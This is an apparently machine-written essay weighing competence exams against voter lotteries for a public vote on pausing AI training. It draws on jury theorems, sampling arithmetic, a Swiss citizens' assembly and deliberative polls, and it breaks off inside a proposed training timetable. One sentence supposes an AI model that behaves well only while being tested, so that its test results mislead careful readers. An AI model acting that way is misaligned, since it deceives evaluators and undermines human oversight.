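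In a vote on pausing AI, the people who passed might know which training runs to stop and how to check that companies had stopped them. But they might know much less about how a pause would affect a nurse who relies on AI to write up notes, or a translator who has lost most of her work to it. They might also misjudge whether people would prefer a sudden halt or a gradual slowdown.

This objection is weaker when the question is narrow and technical, because nobody learns from daily life whether a model can escape from a company's servers. It also partly applies to elected politicians. Méndez cites a 2003 poll in which 72% of Britons felt disconnected from Parliament. The people who passed could commission surveys to find out what others want, though they would have to know what to ask.

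Méndez instead proposes letting citizens, officials and specialists talk to one another, for example through participatory budgeting, where residents help decide how public money is spent. She adds that an exam would make those who failed it more ignorant, because people without a vote have even less reason to inform themselves.

### Large groups and small advantages

An exam also makes the electorate smaller, which can make the majority much less likely to be right. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, if votes are independent and each voter is right more than half the time, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

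It works like repeatedly tossing a coin that is slightly weighted towards heads. Ten tosses may easily produce more tails, but ten thousand probably won't. The table gives the chance that the majority is right:

| Voters | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 51% of the time | Each right 49% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 51% | 49% |
| 11 | 75% | 53% | 47% |
| 101 | 98% | 58% | 42% |
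| 10,001 | Over 99.9% | 98% | 2% |

So 101 fairly good judges and 10,001 people who barely beat a coin toss are equally reliable. When *p* is close to one half, the result depends almost entirely on

$$\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\sqrt{n},$$

where *p* is each voter's chance of being right and *n* is the number of voters. An exam that cut the electorate to a hundredth of its size would have to make the average voter's advantage over a coin toss ten times as large just to break even.

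In the insider example, if the votes were independent, a majority of all 1,000 people would be right more than 99.9% of the time, while a majority of the 250 who passed would be right only about 75% of the time.

The theorem doesn't always favour democracy, as the 49% column shows. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, point out that supporters of expert rule can use the theorem too, by applying it to an electorate made up only of experts. They also say that real votes almost never meet its assumptions.

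### When everyone relies on the same evidence

The most problematic assumption is that votes are independent. A secret ballot prevents voters from copying one another, but it doesn't make their votes independent in the theorem's sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that shared evidence, concepts and methods lead people to make the same mistakes. If one voter is wrong, the evidence was probably misleading, so others are more likely to be wrong too.

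*Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (Strnad, 2025) gives an extreme example. If 3,000 people are each right 52.5% of the time and judge independently, their majority is right 99.7% of the time. If they all take their opinion from one internet post, the majority is right only 52.5% of the time, the same as a single voter.

Usually people read the same evidence and interpret it differently. Dietrich and List (2002) show in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* that, when jurors share the same evidence, a larger jury's chance of being right approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading, and can't get any higher. For example, if the wind blew an innocent person's hair onto the scene of a crime, more jurors would not help, because every careful juror would draw the same wrong conclusion.

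For a vote on AI, the evidence might be an official briefing on the risks. If the briefing points to the right answer with probability *e*, and a majority of voters interprets it correctly with probability *M*, then

$$P(\text{majority is right}) = eM + (1-e)(1-M).$$

The second term is there because voters who misread a misleading briefing end up with the right answer by accident. Suppose the briefing is right 70% of the time and each voter interprets it correctly 60% of the time. Each voter is then right 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% of the time. The table compares them with independent voters who are also right 54% of the time:

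| Voters | Majority right if votes are independent | Majority right if all use one briefing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 54% |
| 11 | 61% | 60% |
| 101 | 79% | 69% |
| 10,001 | Over 99.9% | 70% |

If an exam selects people who interpret the briefing correctly 80% of the time instead of 60%, a council of 11 goes from being right 60% of the time to about 70%. An electorate of 10,001 stays at 70%, because its majority already interpreted the briefing correctly almost every time. Under these assumptions, selecting better readers helps a small council but not a large electorate, which needs a better briefing. If a third of the voters relied on each of three independent briefings, each right 70% of the time, a large electorate would be right about 78% of the time.

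The people who pass an AI exam could easily share more mistakes than the public does. They would have studied the same official booklet, and many would have learned about AI from the same papers and the same company test results. Dietrich and List (2004) say in the published version of their article that their model fits many expert panels as well as courts. If an AI model behaved well only while people were testing it, the test results would mislead everyone who read them carefully, and a person who ignored them might do better. But the public also gets much of its information about AI from a few sources, so it is unclear which group's votes would be more independent.

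The encyclopedia describes a deeper tension between the theorem's two assumptions. Votes may be independent given the evidence voters share, but some of that evidence will be misleading, and when it is, most voters will be wrong more than half the time. The two assumptions are therefore almost never true together, and no realistic electorate becomes infallible just by growing.

### Whether there is a right answer

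This arithmetic applies only if one option is correct. In their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann call this the theory's main metaphysical assumption. It holds for a question such as "Would a one-year pause reduce the chance of a catastrophe by 2040?", even if nobody ever finds out the answer. It is less clear whether it holds for "Should there be a pause?", because the answer also depends on values.

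If questions about values also have correct answers, the theorem could apply to the whole decision. Steingrüber and Baum find it awkward to rely on this, because a common reason for letting the public decide what values AI should follow is that nobody knows whether such answers exist. Someone who gives that reason can't comfortably add that majorities are good at finding them.

Voters also have to be trying to find the right answer. Strnad's model explicitly assumes this, which raises Kogelmann's problem again. An engineer who votes to protect her stock options and a patient who votes against a pause because it might delay a treatment are both expressing preferences. Counting such votes shows which preference is more common. If there is no fact about how much a delayed treatment should weigh against the lives of people in 2100, no electorate can be more likely than another to get it right.

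## Drawing voters by lot

A random draw doesn't depend on what people know, own or believe, so a lottery avoids the problem that Ingham and Wiens found with exams. In the earlier example, insiders with ties to AI companies were 20% of the population but 60% of the people who passed. A fair draw would make them about 20% of the voters, though they might still vote out of loyalty to AI companies.

### The exclusionary draw

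In López-Guerra's scheme, the draw only decides who will not vote. The remaining pre-voters are a representative sample of the electorate. If they voted before any training, López-Guerra expects the result would be the same as under universal suffrage. If so, no group could complain that the draw had put it at a disadvantage, and any change in the result would come from the training.

That is roughly right, although many people don't vote in ordinary elections, and some groups vote less than others. If every pre-voter had to take part, the lottery would mirror everyone entitled to vote, so the result could differ from a normal election's even without training.

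López-Guerra leaves most other details open on purpose. A full blueprint would lose readers who disliked one detail, so he asks them to imagine the most appealing version. This makes the scheme hard to criticize, because a defender can answer almost any practical objection by changing a detail. Somebody would have to settle those details before the scheme could be used for a vote on pausing AI training.

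The pool could be wider than today's electorate. In *Una alternativa al sufragio universal* (2016), López-Guerra calls it unjustifiable to deny the vote to prisoners, adolescents, foreign residents or people with intellectual disabilities as whole groups. Switzerland's national citizens' assembly of 2025 drew from people over 16 of any nationality, according to the University of Zurich. Even a pool that wide leaves out people in other countries, whom an AI catastrophe could also kill.

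López-Guerra judges the sample size by whether any social group could reasonably object that the scheme would systematically ignore its interests. He thinks the electorate could number in the tens or hundreds of thousands, far more than a citizens' assembly.

A larger sample also makes bribery more expensive. Someone with $10 million to spend on bribes could offer 20 cents each to 50 million voters, or $1,000 each to 10,000. López-Guerra accepts that bribery is a real danger in a corrupt state. He leaves open whether pre-voters would vote publicly, as legislators do. Public votes would show other citizens how the pre-voters had voted, but they would also let a briber check that a voter had done as agreed.

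He also leaves open whether the state should pay pre-voters, and whether it should compel them to take part. If they can refuse, the group may no longer be representative of the electorate.

### How closely a sample matches the public

A spoonful of well-stirred soup has the same mix of vegetables as the pot, provided the spoon is big enough. López-Guerra uses this comparison to explain the draw, and some simple statistics can tell us how big the spoon has to be. If a share *p* of the public favours a pause and the state draws *n* people at random, then in 95% of draws the share in favour will be within about

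$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

of the true figure. When opinion is evenly split, this margin of error is about 15 percentage points for 40 people and 3 for 1,000. A group that makes up a share *g* of the public will be missing from the draw altogether with probability $(1-g)^n$.

| People drawn | Margin of error | Chance that a 2% group is missing | Chance that a view held by 45% becomes the majority |
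|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15 points | 45% | 21% |
| 101 | 10 points | 13% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 3 points | Almost zero | Less than 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1 point | Almost zero | Almost zero |

With 40 people there is also a 10% chance of a tie. The missing 2% could be patients with a rare disease who hope that AI will speed up a treatment, and a draw of 40 has a roughly even chance of giving at least one of them a vote.

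López-Guerra gives the example of drawing 1,000 pre-voters from an electorate of 100 million. A group of 500,000 people, or 0.5%, would have five pre-voters on average, and between one and eleven in 99% of draws. He counts that as a systematic presence. Over many elections, high and low draws would average out. But a vote on pausing AI might happen only once, and a group that got one pre-voter instead of five would lose most of its weight in that vote.

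The size of the country hardly affects how many people are needed. Caragiannis, Micha and Peters (2024), in *Can a Few Decide for Many?*, place citizens and policy options on an imaginary map, where distance represents dissatisfaction. They add up the distances from all citizens to the option that a panel picks, and compare this with the total for the best option. To keep the expected total within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the best, a random panel needs on the order of

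$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{m}{\varepsilon}$$

members, where *m* is the number of options. The population does not appear in the formula. Halving the permitted error takes at least four times as many people, while extra options add comparatively few.

Caragiannis and colleagues also found an advantage in choosing panels at random. A small panel picked by a fixed rule can make a choice almost five times as bad as the best option. If everyone has an equal chance of being drawn, the panel's choice is less than three times as bad on average, even if the panel is only one person. A simple draw can still produce a terrible panel through bad luck. A more elaborate method called Fair Greedy Capture prevents the worst cases by guaranteeing seats to every large enough group of similar people, while keeping everyone's chance of selection equal.

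Measured by the number of people disappointed, most of a draw's mistakes do little harm, because they happen when opinion is close. If a 45% minority wins, the result disappoints 55 people in every 100 instead of 45, and a 30% minority would almost never win a vote among 101 people drawn by lot. But this count doesn't measure how bad a catastrophe would be, which doesn't depend on how close the vote was.

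Juries are a poor guide to how many voters to draw, as *The Panel Complexity of Sortition* (2025) points out. A random sample of twelve people has a margin of error of about 28 percentage points. That matters less in a courtroom, where jurors judge evidence about one defendant, than in a vote where the people drawn represent a whole country.

### When people can refuse

All these figures assume that everyone selected takes part, but most people invited to citizens' assemblies decline. Some groups decline more often than others, so a panel drawn with equal chances for each volunteer would probably be too old and too highly educated, according to *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026).

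A citizens' assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland shows how this happens. The AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organized it with the University of Geneva in November 2025. The EPFL AI Center's final report, *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), gives figures for each stage.

The Swiss statistical office supplied 7,000 random addresses, balanced by age and sex. The organizers sent each one a short questionnaire about AI and asked who could attend for four days. Of the 734 people who replied, 177 were willing and available, and 40 eventually took part. At about 25 volunteers per 1,000 letters, the state would have to invite about 400,000 people to find 10,000 pre-voters.

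The organizers blame the low response partly on short deadlines and partly on the technical subject, which may have put off people who felt they knew too little about AI. If so, the effect was a bit like that of a competence exam, except that people judged their own competence.

The make-up of the group changed at each stage. The political figures use a scale from 0 (far left) to 10 (far right) and leave out people who did not answer:

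| | Replied (734) | Volunteered (177) | Took part (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Left (0–3) | 25.8% | 27.3% | 29.7% |
| Centre (4–7) | 63.0% | 65.8% | 62.2% |
| Right (8–10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |
| Lives in the canton of Vaud | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |

Graduates were more likely to volunteer, and people on the right were much less likely to. The organizers corrected for this with a weighted draw. They set targets for age, sex, education and politics, based on population statistics and the replies. They then gave each volunteer a probability of selection that would bring the group as close as possible to all the targets. When someone dropped out, they drew a replacement in the same way.

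The correction worked fairly well for education but only partly for politics, where the 8.1% on the political right amounted to three people. Eight of the 40 people came from the canton of Jura, which the EPFL AI Center attributes to chance and a few refusals.

The correction also gave volunteers unequal chances. About 87 of the 177 were graduates, and 15 of them (17%) took part, compared with 25 (28%) of the 90 or so others. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) explains that organizers who correct a skewed pool cannot give everyone in it exactly the same chance, though they can keep the chances as close as possible. López-Guerra wants both a faithful miniature and an equal chance for everyone, but if people can refuse, he will usually have to give up some of one to get the other.

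Weighting also corrects only for the traits that organizers choose, and the EPFL targets did not include opinions about AI. Suppose 45% of the public favours a pause, and 3% of these people volunteer, compared with 2% of everyone else. Supporters of a pause would then be

$$\frac{0.45 \times 3\%}{0.45 \times 3\% + 0.55 \times 2\%} \approx 55\%$$

of the volunteers. Among 101 people drawn from those volunteers, a pause would win about 85% of the time, instead of 16% with a fair draw from the public. Drawing 10,001 people would make things worse, because the wrong side would then win almost every time. A bigger sample protects against bad luck, but does nothing about who volunteers.

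Organizers could ask about a pause in the first letter and weight the draw by the answers, but they still wouldn't know the views of the 90% who never replied. More volunteers would help, but the national Swiss assembly also had a skewed pool, even though about 9% of the people contacted registered. University of Zurich's *Composition* reports that most of the 2,004 people who registered were men and that a second draw corrected the imbalance among the final 100.

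Compulsory service, as on juries, would remove most of this bias, and López-Guerra's miniature seems to need it. But the state would have to excuse some people, such as those who are ill or caring for someone, and each ground for an excuse would bring back a little of the bias. With good pay, fewer people would need to be excused.

### What the Swiss assembly did

The 40 participants met over two weekends. On the first day they agreed on rules for discussion, heard an introduction to AI from Marcel Salathé, who co-directs EPFL's AI centre, and talked with two members of the Swiss parliament about regulation and data security. The second day began with an exercise on equality, meant to make people aware that some of them might dominate the discussion. After more expert talks, they worked in groups on the issues that mattered most to them and ended with eight clusters of issues.

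On the third day, they cut the eight to five and set objectives for each. On the fourth, they wrote proposals, debated them together and settled some disagreements by vote, while the organizers edited the text live on a large screen. They did all of this without AI.

The EPFL AI Center counts 20 proposals, although its English list has 19. The participants asked for a federal AI office, lasting funding for research at EPFL and elsewhere, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for human-made work, and a task force against cybercrime.

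None of the proposals deals with extinction, loss of control or a pause, although 63% of questionnaire respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. According to EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*, 40% made preventing uncontrolled AI one of their two priorities for Swiss policy. The participants came closest to these issues in their preamble, which calls for limits on AI's power to make decisions by itself. They chose their own agenda, so the proposals don't show how they would have voted on a pause. A government that wants a group drawn by lot to consider catastrophe should probably ask it about that directly.

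### An equal chance or an equal vote

Unlike an exam, a fair draw excludes people without anyone judging them less competent, and López-Guerra thinks this is enough to treat people as equals. He imagines a society that regularly picks citizens at random to be "billionaires for a day", who enjoy every luxury for 24 hours and then return to their ordinary lives. He argues that nobody would come to see them as superiors, because they hold the position so briefly and anyone could be next. The same should be true of voters chosen by lot.

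López-Guerra acknowledges that the billionaires' day has no lasting consequences, whereas the voters' decisions affect everyone. But he argues that a non-voter could still tell a voter that the choice was pure luck, that it could have been anyone, and that the non-voter might be chosen next time.

The reply's point about next time is weak when the decision is about AI, since a catastrophe might leave no next time. It is not very strong in ordinary elections either. If a country of 50 million adults drew 10,000 voters for each election, someone who lived through 20 elections would have about a 0.4% chance of ever voting. The rest of the reply still holds, because nobody treated the non-voter as inferior.

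Jakobi (2019), in *The Egalitarian Quality of Lottocracy*, goes further and argues that an equal chance in a draw is just as egalitarian as an equally weighted vote. Some arithmetic supports this. In the country of 50 million, each person has a 1 in 5,000 chance of holding one ten-thousandth of the power, which averages one fifty-millionth, the same as under universal suffrage. But people's power is equal only on average, and after the draw 4,999 out of 5,000 would have no vote.

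Stone argues in *Equality, Democracy, and the Right to Vote* that a lottery is the right way to distribute a good when everyone has an equal claim to it and there isn't enough to go round. Votes aren't scarce, since a state can print a ballot for everybody, but places on a good training course might be. So on Stone's principle, a lottery for votes on AI seems fair only if voters need the training and the state can't afford to train everyone.

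Critics think the scheme abandons democracy. *On Two Anti-Democratic Uses of Sortition* argues that it conflicts with rule by the people, understood as equally valuable and fully participating members of a self-governing community. The political theorists Cristina Lafont and Nadia Urbinati make a similar argument in a 2024 book against lottocracy, which would give political power to randomly chosen citizens. According to Pénigaud de Mourgues's summary in *The Oasis and the Mirage*, they argue that voters in an election exercise power together, because by choosing between parties they all help set the limits within which representatives must act, while a lottery equalizes only the chance of being one of the few who rule everyone else. Lafont and Urbinati also reject the idea that the others need no say because the chosen group resembles them. They see in this idea the populist assumption that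 the people have a single will that someone can embody.

López-Guerra's original scheme partly escapes this criticism because his voters would choose representatives rather than make law. That defence would not apply to a vote on pausing AI, because the people drawn would decide the matter directly. Yamaguchi (2023) already classes the lottery as a kind of lottocracy in *参政権くじ引き制はエピストクラシーか* ("Is the enfranchisement lottery an epistocracy?").

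Pénigaud de Mourgues thinks Lafont and Urbinati are unfair to their opponents, because nobody would seriously claim authority over other people just for being like them. Only the public's consent could entitle a randomly chosen assembly to govern, so in practice it would have to give the public its reasons. That seems right for an assembly that publishes a report, but pre-voters who cast secret ballots would not have to explain anything. A state that wanted their reasons would have to ask for a written statement as well.

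Lafont and Urbinati would use randomly chosen groups to inform other citizens instead of replacing them. The US state of Oregon has done this with small panels that study a ballot measure, hear from advocates and experts, and write a statement for all voters, as *The New Mathematics of Democracy* describes. In a vote about AI, everyone would still have an equal vote, but most people would have read a page or two at most.

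Some theorists also value mass elections as occasions when everyone visibly counts. López-Guerra answers that this takes the value of democracy for granted. Another worry, which goes back to Mill, is that people who have nothing to do for their country will stop caring about it. López-Guerra knows of no evidence for this, and argues that people without a vote would have at least as much reason to inform themselves as voters have now. Both objections are weaker for decisions about AI, because citizens have no direct vote on them to lose.

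### Whether the losers would accept the result

López-Guerra at first judged universal suffrage better on balance than the lottery he had invented, at least provisionally. In *The enfranchisement lottery* (2011), he compared the two purely by their likely consequences. He argued that the lottery would improve results by creating a better-informed electorate, but that universal suffrage was more likely to produce elections that people see as fair, which helps to keep a country stable.

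The danger is greatest when polls contradict the result. Suppose the voters chosen by lot reject a pause in AI training, while every poll finds that the public wants one. This could easily happen, since the Swiss participants viewed AI more favourably after their four days than before. The losing side could then say that the draw was rigged. Officials couldn't check the draw with a recount, as they can with votes, and if they held a new draw, the losing side could call that rigged too.

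López-Guerra made this point in the comments under *The Enfranchisement Lottery*, a post on the blog Equality by Lot that replied to his article. The blogger believed that prosperity and habit keep democracies stable, whatever the voting system. In 2000 more Americans voted for Al Gore than for George W. Bush, and nobody rose up when Bush became president. People also accept lotteries readily enough, and the losers don't attack the winners.

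López-Guerra answered that the United States and Britain are unusual because they are rich, have a fairly strong rule of law and are used to representative government. In a poor country with a history of corruption, the leaders of a losing party might gain from a false claim of fraud, and people could die in the resulting conflict.

In the same discussion he suggested a compromise called the nomination lottery. Randomly chosen citizens would pick the candidates, and everyone would then vote. In a version for AI, trained citizens might work out the terms of a pause and put them to a referendum. Ireland did something like this on abortion, when a citizens' assembly recommended repealing the constitutional ban and voters agreed in 2018.

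López-Guerra had worried about stability, but by 2016 he held that a country could justly adopt the lottery if it had the rule of law, little corruption and high trust in public institutions. He gave Sweden as an example. He still thought the draw would be easier to discredit than an ordinary election, because few people would understand how it worked.

An electoral lottery would also have to be more random than some other official lotteries. In the draft for the Vietnam War, men born in certain months had a higher chance of conscription. The US courts let the results stand because the bias was accidental and irrelevant to the draft's purpose. López-Guerra thinks even an accidental bias would be unacceptable in an electoral lottery, since it might affect who wins.

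A government could let people check the draw by numbering everyone eligible and drawing numbers on television with lottery balls. But the public could verify who had been chosen only if the government published the names, which would tell bribers whom to approach. A weighted draw like EPFL's, with replacements for people who dropped out, would be harder for outsiders to follow.

In his later defence of the scheme, López-Guerra calls the lottery "undefeated". This verdict is more favourable than his 2011 one, but it answers a different question. In 2011 he asked which system was better on balance. He now asks whether any other voting system is clearly better in the places where the lottery would work best, and finds none. The two conclusions are compatible. The lottery is also undefeated partly because no country has tried it, so it has had no chance to fail. Being undefeated may make it worth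 considering, but is weak support for using it first on a decision that could end in catastrophe.

Even rich and law-abiding countries may not have the trust that López-Guerra requires. In the EPFL survey, only 42% of respondents had high trust in the Swiss authorities to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 57% for universities and 10% for technology companies. The survey had no question about who should run a lottery, but a government that wanted people to accept the result of a vote on AI might be wise to let someone else run the draw.

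## Training the people drawn

People drawn by lot know as little about AI as the public does, so the lottery depends on training them, and Brennan doubts that training can do much. In *Against Democracy* he points out that most undergraduates still don't understand basic microeconomics after a semester, so he expects little from a couple of days of discussion. A semester course at an American university has about 45 hours of class, plus homework, while a weekend has room for about 12 hours.

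López-Guerra concedes that the training might fail or cost too much if voters had to understand the social science behind every policy, but he denies that they have to.

### How much a voter needs to know

López-Guerra judges competence relative to the task, and thinks a voter's task is fairly modest. Voters only have to rank a few options, or perhaps just pick the best one, without measuring how good each one is. If two options are so alike that voters can't tell which is better, a mistake does little harm.

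That last point is reassuring when two candidates are similar, but much less so for AI. Pausing AI training could have enormously different results from continuing it, and voters may struggle to tell which is better because nobody knows how large the danger is. They could then easily make a very harmful mistake.

López-Guerra distinguishes three kinds of knowledge a voter might need. The most basic is knowing what a policy will probably do, such as how much a one-year pause would reduce the chance of a catastrophe. The second is knowing why it would do that, which here means understanding how training produces dangerous abilities. The most demanding is knowing how to find such things out, as a researcher does.

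Brennan seems to want voters to have the second kind. López-Guerra thinks the first is enough, and calls the opposite view the "expertise fallacy", the belief that people must be experts themselves to use expert knowledge properly. The parents of a child with a brain tumour can decide competently about surgery without studying neurology, by consulting several qualified neurologists and following the advice that emerges.

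López-Guerra would give voters this knowledge through a scoring panel. Candidates would have to make specific proposals and state the benefits they expected. Fifty tenured economics professors, drawn at random, would score the economic proposals, and the pre-voters would see the scores. As a model, he points to the IGM Economic Experts Panel at the University of Chicago, which considered whether the Republican tax reform of 2017 would lead to growth, as its supporters claimed. With answers weighted by each economist's confidence, 2% agreed that it would and none strongly agreed. Members could also answer that they were uncertain, so the other 98% did not necessarily expect the reform to fail. But a voter could learn from the result that the supporters' main claim had almost no expert backing.

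López-Guerra says that his readers learned this by reading two sentences, and that it is more useful to a voter than all of microeconomics. But if two sentences are enough, a government could print them on every ballot and keep universal suffrage. The lottery is only worthwhile if ordinary voters would ignore or distrust the sentences. They might well do so, because a single vote almost never changes the result. So the training would mainly give people time to absorb the information and a reason to bother.

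The legal scholar Ilya Somin objects that no training could last long enough to cover every issue a modern government deals with. López-Guerra answers that a voting scheme only has to do better than the alternatives, not eliminate ignorance. Somin's objection is much weaker if the vote is only about limits on AI training, because all four days of training could then be spent on that question.

### When the experts disagree

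Scoring panels work well if experts largely agree. On AI, experts might agree about whether inspectors could detect a secret training run, or how long a pause would delay a new medicine. Pre-voters could take such answers on trust, much as the parents do. They might also start from the work of a standing body. In July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), co-chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, published a preliminary assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts.

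A panel of AI experts would split on the size of the risk. In Field's survey, 43% of AI experts agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated. If organizers drew 50 experts at random from a profession with those opinions, there would be about a 13% chance that more than half the panel called the risks overstated. Whether the organizers drew from safety researchers or from industry would affect the panel's opinions more than chance would.

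Suppose 30 members of the panel put the chance of catastrophe at 0.5% and the other 20 put it at 20%. The panel's "aggregated advice" then depends on how somebody combines the answers:

| Method | Combined estimate |
|---|---|
| Median (the middle answer) | 0.5% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 2.3% |
| Ordinary average | 8.3% |

The median would stay the same if the worried minority said 90% instead of 20%. The ordinary average suits someone who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right and wants to work out an expected loss. Some forecasters prefer a compromise, the geometric mean, which multiplies the 50 experts' odds together and takes the fiftieth root. Pre-voters who saw only one of these numbers could easily believe the experts had reached a conclusion.

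Organizers should therefore show the whole spread. Pre-voters could then check whether the disagreement affects how they would rank the options. Say that the ballot has three options: no new limit, compulsory safety tests before each larger training run, or a one-year pause. Count the cost of the pause as 1 and the cost of a catastrophe as 1,000. The pause removes 10% of the risk. The tests cost 0.1 and remove 4%. The table shows the expected benefit of each option minus its cost:

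| Option | If the risk is 0.5% | If the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| No new limit | 0 | 0 |
| Safety tests | +0.1 | +7.9 |
| One-year pause | −0.5 | +19 |

The tests are better than no new limit under either estimate, so pre-voters can reject "no new limit" without deciding which experts are right. They still have to choose between the tests and the pause. With these figures, the pause is better if the risk is above 1.5% and the tests are better if it is below. López-Guerra's idea of a modest task helps most here, because pre-voters only need to judge which side of 1.5% the risk falls on.

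The example assumes that the experts agree about how much each option costs and how well it works. If they also disagree about those, pre-voters may not be able to safely reject any option.

Even in the easier case, someone has to form a view about 1.5%, and the comparison with neurologists starts to support Brennan. If half the neurologists recommended surgery and half thought it would kill the child, sensible parents would ask both sides why, how often each had been right before, and whether any of the surgeons earned more by operating. Pre-voters could ask AI experts the same things, but good records won't settle much, because researchers have learned almost nothing from accuracy on short-term forecasts about who is right on long-term risk. So pre-voters would have to follow some of the reasons, which is the second kind of knowledge. That is more than López-Guerra requires for elections,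 but much less than a course in economics, since it covers only the reasoning behind one dispute.

### What people have learned in forums on AI

The best evidence on how much people can learn in a few days comes from deliberative polls, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organizers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants discuss the issues in small groups and question experts who disagree, then take the survey again. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) reviews research finding that participants gain knowledge and often change their opinions, and that opposing sides can move closer together on complicated policies.

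Fishkin's Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford has organized several of these polls on AI. In October 2025 it brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, and compared them with control groups of 273 and 67 who did not deliberate. The subject was Colorado's law on predictive algorithms that make decisions about people in areas such as work, health care and housing, according to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. The poll did not cover generative AI or catastrophic risks. The lab's summary lists the topics but gives no figures for what participants learned or how their opinions changed. Any figures for Colorado alone would be rough, because a random sample of 52 has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

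In May 2026 Colorado's legislature passed a weaker version of the law and delayed it again, according to The Colorado Sun's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026). Anyone who had learned the old rules in October would have needed a new briefing seven months later.

In November 2025 the lab held a forum with 503 people from the United States and India on AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal took part in the project. Academics and non-profit groups checked the briefing for balance, according to Stanford CDDRL's *People Shaping AI*. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones, though they became more open to these if the user had to approve the final step. They also wanted agents to ask about a user's cultural norms instead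 of guessing. The guiding questions, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. These questions don't lead naturally to whether anyone should build more powerful systems. Neither the Stanford nor the Meta account mentions catastrophic risk or reports knowledge scores.

An earlier forum did publish scores. In October 2023, Meta and the Stanford lab held a weekend of online discussion about chatbots for 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, report the share of participants who answered each of five questions correctly before and after:

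| Question | United States | Germany | Spain | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is a way of using AI chatbots? | 69% → 76% | 40% → 45% | 60% → 63% | 40% → 45% |
| What are some challenges of using them? | 51% → 63% | 31% → 43% | 33% → 47% | 23% → 26% |
| How do they work? | 30% → 37% | 44% → 49% | 41% → 47% | 38% → 37% |
| What does it mean when they hallucinate? | 34% → 50% | 40% → 60% | 29% → 46% | 25% → 33% |
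| What data do large language models train on? | 20% → 24% | 28% → 41% | 13% → 21% | 23% → 27% |

The Americans' average score rose from 2 out of 5 to 2.5, and the Brazilians' rose by less than 0.2. The briefing materials contained everything needed to answer all five questions, but three quarters of the Americans still couldn't identify what language models train on, one of the most basic facts about AI training.

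These poor results may understate how competent pre-voters could become in a weekend, because the organizers were collecting opinions rather than running a course. Participants had to work through 38 policy proposals, from where chatbots should get their information to whether people should be able to have romantic relationships with them, which left little time for learning facts. A training programme for one vote could spend far longer on each point.

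Chang and colleagues also found that, on questions with a single right answer, scores rose most where fewer people chose "don't know" after the forum. They take this as a sign that participants mostly filled gaps in their knowledge rather than gave up false beliefs. For a vote on AI, shared misconceptions are a bigger danger than gaps in knowledge because they don't cancel out. The forum offers little evidence that a weekend can correct them.

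Another Meta forum, in October 2024, had about 900 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that they too understood some facts better afterwards but still found the technical ones, including those about hallucinations, hard.

The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact also rose in all four countries in 2023, from 50% to 54% in the United States and from 66% to 75% in Spain. It rose sharply in several countries in 2024, and participants in the Swiss assembly also came to view AI more favourably. These events dealt with everyday uses of AI, where learning more mostly means discovering what it is good for. The lab's list of *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* covers chatbots, agents and the integrity of information. Someone who wants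 a pause might worry that any training on AI will make people less willing to vote for one, but a few days spent on loss of control could push opinion the other way.

The closest parallel to a vote on catastrophic risk may be South Korea's 2017 deliberative poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors at Shin-Kori. Organizers surveyed participants before they received any information, after they had studied the materials, and after a three-day session. Among those who took a side, support for finishing the reactors was 57.0%, then 59.3%, then 59.2%, according to *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), so the three days of discussion barely changed the balance. These figures leave out undecided participants, so they don't show how many people the sessions helped to decide. Some participants may also have switched sides in opposite directions, leaving the totals about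 the same.

The same paper tested whether AI agents could replace the participants. The researchers gave the agents real people's survey records, but the agents reproduced neither the panel's starting opinions nor the way those opinions later changed. A state therefore couldn't save money by simulating the training.

AI might still be useful as a tutor. Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans chat with one of six AI models for an average of about ten minutes. Most discussed policies that earlier deliberative polls had covered, while a control group talked about travel. Discussing the policies tended to move opinions in the same direction as the polls had. The polls had also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, but the chats did not. Meeting people who disagree seems to narrow that gap in a way that a chatbot alone doesn't, so an AI tutor could supplement group discussion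 but would be a poor replacement for it.

### A four-day programme

Pre-voters choosing between no new limit, safety tests and a pause could train for 24 hours over two weekends, with two weeks in between. A possible timetable:

| Hour | What happens |
|---|---|
| **Day 1** | **The question** |
| 1 | Organizers explain the three options. Pre-voters cast a secret practice vote, which organizers keep for comparison. |
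| 2 | An engineer shows how a company trains a model and what a limit would restrict. |
| 3 | Pre-voters try out current systems on tasks they know from their own work. |
| 4 | They learn what safety tests can and can't show, using examples such as 300 clean runs. |
| 5 | They practise weighing small chances of large losses. |
| 6 | Small groups write questions for the experts. |
| **Day 2** | **The dispute** |
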